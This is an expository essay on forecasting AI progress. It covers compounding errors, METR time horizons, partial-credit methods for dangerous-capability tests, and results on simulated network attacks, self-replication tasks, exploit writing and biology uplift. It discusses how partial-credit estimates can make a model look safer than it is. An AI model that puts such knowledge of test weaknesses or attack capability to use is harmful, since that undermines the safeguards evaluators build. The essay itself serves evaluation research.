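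In some cases, reinforcement learning appears to do more than make existing solutions more frequent. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general rule from the other obstacles. Prakash and Buvanesh's model, after training only on five-branch puzzles, solved about 65% of the ten-branch puzzles it had previously failed to solve.

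Sun and colleagues tested how far such transfer goes by training a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model separately learned skills such as handling gravity and handling a moving container, and then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different approach, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat perfectly. A trained model can therefore combine familiar skills to solve problems that the base model almost never solved, but there is much less evidence that rewarding success alone leads models to new kinds of solution.

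## Long tasks and the compounding of errors

An AI agent that repairs a large program has to find the relevant files, work out the cause of the fault, change the code and check the result. It may be good at each of these steps and still rarely finish, because small chances of error build up. Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of them must go right, and each succeeds independently with the same probability:

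| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 32 | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 19% | 14 steps |
| 0.98 | 52% | 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 72% | 69 steps |

The arithmetic is the same as for exact match on a long answer, with steps in place of tokens. The last column is more useful to a forecaster, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time. An agent with 90% accuracy per step would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would score zero in any ordinary test. But if developers keep cutting the error rate by the same proportion each year, a forecaster can measure how the length of task that agents complete half the time grows and estimate when it will reach 100 steps.

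### Relaxing the assumptions

Modest differences in reliability between steps have little effect on how often the agent completes the task. If 31 steps succeed 99% of the time and the other succeeds 67% of the time, the average is 98%, and the agent completes the task 49% of the time, compared with 52% if every step succeeded 98% of the time.

One very hard step can keep the success rate of a whole task low, as one hard digit does in a long sum. If the agent gets the hard step right only 1% of the time, it completes 0.7% of tasks, and perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise this only to 1%. If the next model gets the hard step right 99% of the time, it completes 72% of tasks, although average accuracy per step rises only from 96% to 99%. Forecasters therefore need to track the weakest step, which may itself be lock-like, such as finding the one idea that a proof depends on.

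Errors can also cluster, which makes success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets each step right 90% of the time on the rest. It completes 52% of 32-step tasks and 50% of 64-step tasks. If its errors were independent, with the same average accuracy, it would complete 19% and 4%. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites evidence that real agents' failures cluster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined sets of repeated attempts at the same software task and found that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of them. If the attempts were independent, that figure would have been about 60%.

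The simple formula also assumes that any mistake fails the task. If an agent gets 95% of steps right at first and then notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 1% and it completes the 32-step task 72% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found signs that agents were getting better at noticing and repairing mistakes. It compared transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, a later OpenAI reasoning model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in 2. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and the tasks it failed were harder.

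### Two watchmakers

In the paper where he imagined the ten-dial safe, Simon also used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why recoverable partial work matters. Hora and Tempus both build watches of 1,000 parts, and both have to put their work down whenever a customer phones. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora assembles units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone interrupts Hora, he loses only the unit he is working on.

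With a 1% chance of interruption per part, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. This was a rough calculation that charged Hora for five parts per attempt at a unit, although most attempts succeed and use ten. Counting every part gives a ratio of about 2,000:

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus attaches per finished watch | Parts Hora attaches per finished watch |
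|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 |
| 0.5% | 29,900 | 1,141 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |

Suppose each watchmaker has time to attach 30,000 parts. At the highest interruption rate, Tempus has about a 1% chance of finishing even one watch. At the middle rate he finishes about one, and at the lowest about 17. Hora finishes about 26 at every rate. An improvement in reliability that is barely noticeable in Hora's output therefore looks like a sudden breakthrough in Tempus's.

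A programming agent can work like Hora by saving each version that passes its tests and returning to the last one when something goes wrong. But Hora always knows that a finished unit is sound, whereas an agent whose tests miss a fault may build on the faulty version for hours and then lose most of the work.

### METR's time horizon

In real work, people can divide the same job into five steps or fifty. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. For their 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

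The researchers used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totalling about 2,500 hours. They took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, except for 21 tasks whose times they estimated. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. If a task had a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance.

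For each agent, they fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, β sets the steepness, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon completes 88% of six-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour ones. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself takes, which may be much less than an hour.

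The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The horizon works as a measure of progress because it combines all-or-nothing results on tasks of many lengths. Success on eight-hour tasks would have stayed close to zero between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but the horizon rose to about four minutes.

The method depends on human time, meaning how long a task takes people, being a good guide to the task's difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models on a later set of 228 tasks, and found that difficulty barely changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate because METR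 had no valid measurement.

### Why success falls with length

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Success then falls like the activity of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

success = 2^(−t / h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour ones. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord found that it fitted METR's data about as well overall as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, since lowering the chance of failure per minute lengthens both by the same factor.

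Other results fit a constant hazard less well. It would make the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between a quarter and a sixth more generally. The constant-hazard model clearly fails for METR's human testers. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, though Ord notes that mixing stronger and weaker testers in one graph would also have this effect.

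Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the steps instead. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the chances of doing each necessary step well enough, given that the earlier ones went well, then

success = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ = e^(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ))

where each s is −log P, the same measure of surprise used for tokens. This is true by definition and allows the steps to depend on each other. The real assumption is that the total surprise grows roughly as a power of the number of steps. If it grows in direct proportion, the result is Ord's half-life. If it grows as the square root, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 25% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% on Ord's model.

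METR's curve tended to be wrong in similar ways for groups of models, and Ududec was trying to explain this pattern. The step model removed it, but a similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, and Ududec did not know why.

By February 2026, Ord had concluded from later analyses that agents' hazard falls as a task goes on. But Zhao proved that METR's curve cannot establish this. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one. Average success is 50% at one hour, 41% at two and 33% at four. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are easy.

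Repeated attempts can help to separate these explanations. In this example, the chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the chance of completing a two-hour task once. If the hazard is constant, these two chances are always equal, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If two successes at a one-hour task are more likely than one success at a two-hour task, the hazard rises within tasks.

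When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's first data release, the five most capable models all showed signs of a rising hazard. The second release gave mixed results, and the signs disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and a rising hazard could mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Testing agents on the same task at several lengths would give better evidence.

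### How steep the curve is

Even when errors compound, average success on tasks of a given length may rise gradually. On Ord's model, it rises from 5% to 95% as the horizon grows 58-fold, which takes about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months. On a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon, the same rise requires 930-fold growth, which takes nearly six years. The success rate on a single task can rise much faster than the average, because agents tend to succeed or fail at a given task consistently.

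The rise may be gentler still in ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from a US government list of occupations. They rated 60% of the responses good enough to use without edits. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that would take a human ten times as long.

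Mertens and colleagues also refitted METR's data, where the slope was four times as steep. At that slope, making a task ten times longer would reduce success from 60% to 34%. The curve for a single agent is probably steeper, because pooling strong and weak agents flattens the slope. If an agent's 80% time horizon were one-fifth of its 50% horizon, the same increase in length would reduce its success from 60% to 17%.

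The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks made little difference. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the gap only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, are relatively deterministic. In about half of the 22 job families they studied, length had no detectable effect on success. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, but longer ones were not measurably harder.

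The survey's design probably matters too, because each prompt contained all the necessary information and the model answered with a single text of at most 700 words. A job that takes a person several days may therefore have required little sequential work from the model. The study is good evidence that the time a person needs is a poor measure of difficulty for many text tasks, but it is weak evidence about whether the same holds for agents that must take hundreds of actions, each depending on the last.

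It also gives a reason not to equate a fast-growing horizon with sudden gains. In these data, the task length that the best models could manage at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's original trend. Yet success on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success lengthens the horizon a lot.

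### How well the horizon has forecast

Horizons have grown faster than the original trend. Starting from GPT-4's four-minute horizon in March 2023, a doubling every seven months would have led to a 12-hour horizon in mid-2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the change to reasoning models. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including METR's horizon, and the best fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers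 have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Forecasters who used only the earlier models had no data for estimating the steeper line.

Forecasts that allowed for faster growth could also be too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Cotra withdrew that forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could still be measured.

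Cotra also gives a reason the horizon might grow even faster. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but a year-long software project is usually a collection of smaller jobs connected by documents and tests. An agent that reliably handled two-week jobs might then be able to complete projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project cleanly can take months.

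METR's tasks are now too easy for measuring the best models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and the old chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the range. In a 2026 research note, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The horizons' growth rate is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

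METR released a new version in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

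Horizons in everyday work may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

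Part of the gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues tested fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents performed as expected from the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes. If the companies' figures are based on their own staff's times, this could explain a substantial part of the difference, but not a factor of 133.

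## Partial credit in dangerous-capability tests

A time horizon combines results from tasks of many lengths. People who test models for dangerous abilities often care instead about one chain of actions, such as breaking into a company's network and then taking full control of it. The worst harm follows only if the whole chain works. But the tests need to give warning before a model can complete the chain, so that developers and governments have time to prepare safeguards.

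Low success rates matter more in dangerous-capability tests than in ordinary benchmarks. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time is of little use to most customers, but an attacker who runs it a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Evaluators can rarely run that many attempts at a long task. If they make ten and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Many evaluators therefore give partial credit, hoping to learn something from the failures.

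### Milestones and measured help

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced two ways of estimating success rates that are too low to observe directly. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains both and tests their accuracy.

The milestone method divides a task into subtasks that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each one, as if it had already done the earlier ones, and measures how often it succeeds. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

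P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

Suppose a task has four milestones and the model passes each one 10% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, so a hundred attempts would almost certainly all fail. A hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone, and multiplying the four measured rates would give an estimate of the whole-task success rate that is typically off by about 60%. If the milestones are equally long, this takes about as much testing as a hundred attempts at the whole task.

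Højmark and colleagues proved that the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than the direct one, given N attempts at each milestone or N complete attempts. Relative to the square of the true rate p, the two variances are approximately:

- complete attempts: (1/p − 1) / N
- milestones: [(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] / N

In the example, the part before the division by N is 9,999 for complete attempts and 36 for milestones.

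For tasks that a model cannot solve even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues measured how much human help it needed. Before each action, the software samples several possible continuations and sorts them by the probability the model gives them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. Choosing the continuation in position i costs

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

so the first costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the tenth 6.8. These costs correspond to probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to one over an endless list. Multiplying the probabilities for all the expert's choices gives an estimated success rate, so a task that needed 10 bits of help gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024. A hint level fixes in advance how much of the solution the model sees, whereas expert bits measure how much help it turned out to need.

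Both methods can separate models that all score zero. Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, report results for three Google models on ten of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which test whether an agent could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources:

| Model | Tasks completed | Milestones passed | Expert bits needed for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
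| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order but differ in the size of the gap between them. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but needed only 15% less help. Neither figure shows how much better a model would have to be to complete a task.

### Why the estimates come out too low

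Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could already do some of the time, so that they could compare the estimates with real success rates. The tasks involved short programs, logic and arithmetic. The researchers chose tasks whose steps depended heavily on each other, which favours the milestone method. They ran 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone.

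The milestone estimates were good when an attempt counted as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The measured success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven. The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, averaging 44% against a real success rate of 58%. On a task about quantities of freon, the estimate was 56% and the actual success rate was 91%.

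The bias arises because milestones describe only one route to the goal. An agent can often do the steps in a different order, skip one, or use a method the evaluator did not foresee. Someone debugging a large program, for instance, could start with any of several faults. Attempts that succeed in these ways add nothing to the product. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of milestones will cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

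The estimate also depends on the state from which the agent starts each milestone. On the task with the lowest success rate, agents passed every milestone in order in 1% of complete attempts. The estimated rate was 0.1% when agents continued from their own earlier work, much of which was poor, and 4.3% when they continued from a human-written solution.

The expert-help estimates were much further off. One task asked the agent to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and repeat this over eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96% of attempts, but the estimate was 0.4%. Each choice counts as one bit of help even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion, and each bit halves the estimate. Eight halvings give 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. The highest estimate on any of the ten tasks was 14%, for a task with a real success rate of 76%.

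Changing the conversion from bits to probability would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that an evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task until it needed as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would then have the same score but very different success rates. Evaluators can still use expert bits to find rare behaviour and to compare models on a single task, but not as probabilities.

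For a safety test, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Clustered failures can also make the estimate too low. If a model completes all four stages of a task on one computer system in ten and none on the rest, its true success rate is 10%. But testing each stage on freshly chosen systems and multiplying the four success rates gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

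### From one attempt to many

An evaluator also has to consider how often someone might use the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examined what evaluators can conclude when a model fails every attempt. On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance that one complete attempt would succeed.

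Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the same forty failures support a limit of 185 attempts. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, they support only 10. With k milestones, a small chance p of passing each and B attempts, the chance of finishing is roughly

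- B × p^k if a failure erases all progress
- (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. This is the difference between Simon's two watchmakers. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. A test report that gives only the success rate of a single attempt leaves out which case applies.

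The limits of 185 and 10 assume that the agent has no other route, that the prepared starting points are as favourable as the ones it would reach on its own, and that it doesn't improve between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that testing the milestones does not check these assumptions.

### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models partial credit on two simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", by counting how many steps of a long attack they complete. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, while "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and has seven. Neither network has active defenders.

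*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average on the 32-step range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for the next major model in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds those for a later version of that model in May:

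| Models tested | 32-step range | 7-step range |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to February 2026 | Best attempt reached 22 steps | Latest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps; best attempt reached 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Averaged 22 steps; finished 3 of 10 attempts | Did not finish |
| Later version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

On the 32-step range, extending the averages in a straight line would have given a badly wrong forecast of when a model would first finish. The average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months, and at that rate it would take about four more years to reach 32. But a model can sometimes finish all 32 steps even when its average is lower. The averages also depend on the token budget, and with 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

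A better forecast would have converted that average into a chance of finishing. Suppose every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then implies a success rate of about 95% per step, so 22% of attempts would finish. An average of 22 implies about 98% per step, so 46% would finish. A reader who made this calculation for Opus 4.6 would have correctly expected the first complete attack very soon.

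Both models finished less often than the calculation implies, since Opus 4.6 never did and Mythos Preview did in 30% of attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but harder steps near the end would have the same effect. The human times support this explanation. The best attempt before April covered 22 of the 32 steps but only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then thought an expert would need. The other ten steps accounted for 8 hours, or three times as long per step. (AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.)

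Mythos Preview's average also combines very different attempts. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failures averaged only about 18. On this range, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed about as many steps on average and finished about as often. The Decoder reports an average of around 22 steps, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 complete attempts out of 10, which became 3 out of 10 in AISI's May results.

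The seven-step range gave much less warning. If all steps are equally hard, an average of 1.3 steps implies a success rate of 57% per step, so about 2% of attempts would complete all seven. To complete all seven 30% of the time, a model would need a success rate of about 84% per step. Most readers of the February figures would have expected that to take several more generations of models. If a company had set an alert threshold at four steps, none of the models tested by February would have reached it.

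AISI cautioned in April that Mythos Preview's failure to finish the range was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. A model that stops at an early obstacle gets a low step count whether or not it could complete the later steps. The later version may have needed to improve mainly at the part where the earlier one got stuck. The milestone method would have helped most here, by starting some attempts beyond that point to test this possibility.

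These are only two ranges, and with ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be chance. The later version's first success on the seven-step range is harder to dismiss. That success came without a new model release, so a test of one version of a model can go out of date within weeks.

### What an average step count can hide

Three models could all average five steps on a ten-step task and have very different chances of finishing it:

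| How the attempts go | Average steps | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| Each step succeeds 87% of the time | 5 | 25% |
| The model always passes five steps and never passes the sixth | 5 | 0% |
| Half of attempts fail at the first step and the rest finish | 5 | 50% |

Partial credit is most informative in the first case, where the steps are about equally hard. Improvement on the early steps is then a reasonable guide to the late ones, and a forecaster can use the compounding formula. In the second case, the score would stay at five however much the model improved at the steps it could already do. Success could then jump as soon as a model solved the one very hard step, as in any task that has one. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by publishing where each attempt stopped, which takes no extra work.

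They can also estimate the difficulty of each step in advance. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, does this for multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system that rates each step by how hard it would be for a person, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and combines the ratings s₁ to sₙ as

ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

It then adds up to two points for the difficulty of planning and coordinating the whole operation. Without those points, ten steps rated 3 combine to 5.3. If one of the ten is rated 8 instead, the total is 8.1, and the nine easy steps contribute almost nothing. A model that completes only those nine has finished 90% of the steps but not the difficult one. However, the ratings measure difficulty for people, and a step that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

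Testing each step separately can also make a model look more capable than it is. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or deal with their own errors. Starting every stage from a prepared state removes those errors from the test. In the Gemma 2 results, each of the three models passed every milestone of at least one task but completed no task from start to finish. With so few attempts, the cause could be poor sequencing or just that several moderate success rates multiply to a low one. Evaluators therefore still need to run complete attempts as a check, even when they expect all of them to fail.

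### Beginners in a laboratory

Biological tests are further complicated because a person usually does the physical work, and the test has to measure how much the AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, about half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. They worked on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses.

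Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming rates of about 40% and 19%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result was therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The researchers had also set a milestone for each task in advance, but fairly late in the procedure, so the milestones did not distinguish well between someone who made substantial early progress and someone who made almost none. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of one task.

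Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so those 21 steps are not independent pieces of evidence. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Partial credit suggested a modest benefit that the completion figures were too sparse to show. The same help might not get many more beginners to the end, since the last steps may need manual skills that a chatbot teaches poorly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

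### When there is too little to mark

Partial-credit scores also have a floor. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher asked 12 models spanning three years of progress to reproduce a study of AI debate. In that study, one program argues for the true label of an image of a digit, another argues for a false label, and a judge that sees only six pixels picks the winner. The researcher checked three attempts by each model against 14 requirements for a correct program.

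When attempts were marked pass or fail, almost all of them failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met on the 14-item checklist had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier. Attempts by models before GPT-3.5 were so confused that they met almost none of the requirements, and a forecaster who had only those attempts would have learned little more from the checklist than from a single pass-or-fail mark. The checklist became useful once models could write a coherent program, even though the program was still wrong.

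The checklist became less useful again near the top of the scale. The programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors. One error was a missing minus sign on the lying program's turns, which made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. A program with that error can meet most of the requirements and still fail to reproduce the study. The experiment covers only one task, chosen as an illustration, so it cannot show how often partial credit rises this far ahead of success. Anyone using the checklist as a warning would also have needed to know how long models would take to correct the last few errors, which the count of requirements does not measure.

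## Whether trends foresaw the gains in hacking and mathematics

In 2026, AI models improved at hacking and mathematics faster than many people who follow the subject had expected. In both fields an attempt usually counts only if all of it works, but evaluators had also collected graded measurements, and some forecasters had predicted when further advances would come. Whether the gains were foreseeable depends on what people measured and predicted beforehand, since almost any rise looks predictable in hindsight.

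### Cyber time horizons

AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon similar to METR's. In each task, the model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system, for instance by taking apart a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

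In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. The suite's six longest tasks each take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

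A rough calculation shows how late a forecast from these trends would have been. A model that always completes eight-hour tasks almost certainly has an 80% horizon of more than four hours. Getting there from 16 minutes takes four doublings:

| Doubling time | Time for four doublings | Date reached, starting from Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November estimate) | 32 months | May 2028 |
| 4.7 months (February estimate) | 19 months | April 2027 |
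| What happened | Under 8 months | By May 2026 |

Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line when it came out, which would make the two forecast dates too late. But to explain the whole gap, it would have had to be at an eighth of the 8-month line's value, or a fifth of the 4.7-month line's.

The February estimate also looked more certain than it was. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The past trend therefore didn't depend on any single model, but the next model could still depart from it. AISI describes the fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Outsiders could not have used the faster estimate, because AISI kept it internal until publishing it alongside the results that departed from it.

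AISI's measurements cannot show how big the gain was. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so a model that completes everything could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few human experts have been timed on them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps models comparable over time but understates their abilities. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

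### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write code that exploits it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at these abilities separately. To measure how well models write exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the linear trend among models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

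Someone who extended that line in March 2026 would have expected a model this good at writing exploits in about November, but one arrived in April. A forecast from the trend in time horizons would have been off by much more. However, nobody could have made this exact forecast, because Epoch AI didn't build the index until June. Much of the jump also comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which appeared only after the first comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those comparisons used benchmarks on which scores were close to the maximum, so the two models looked about equally capable.

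Pass-or-fail results would have given even less warning. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which counts only complete attacks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 steps towards full control of a browser component, so a 2025 version might have shown progress while complete exploits were still rare.

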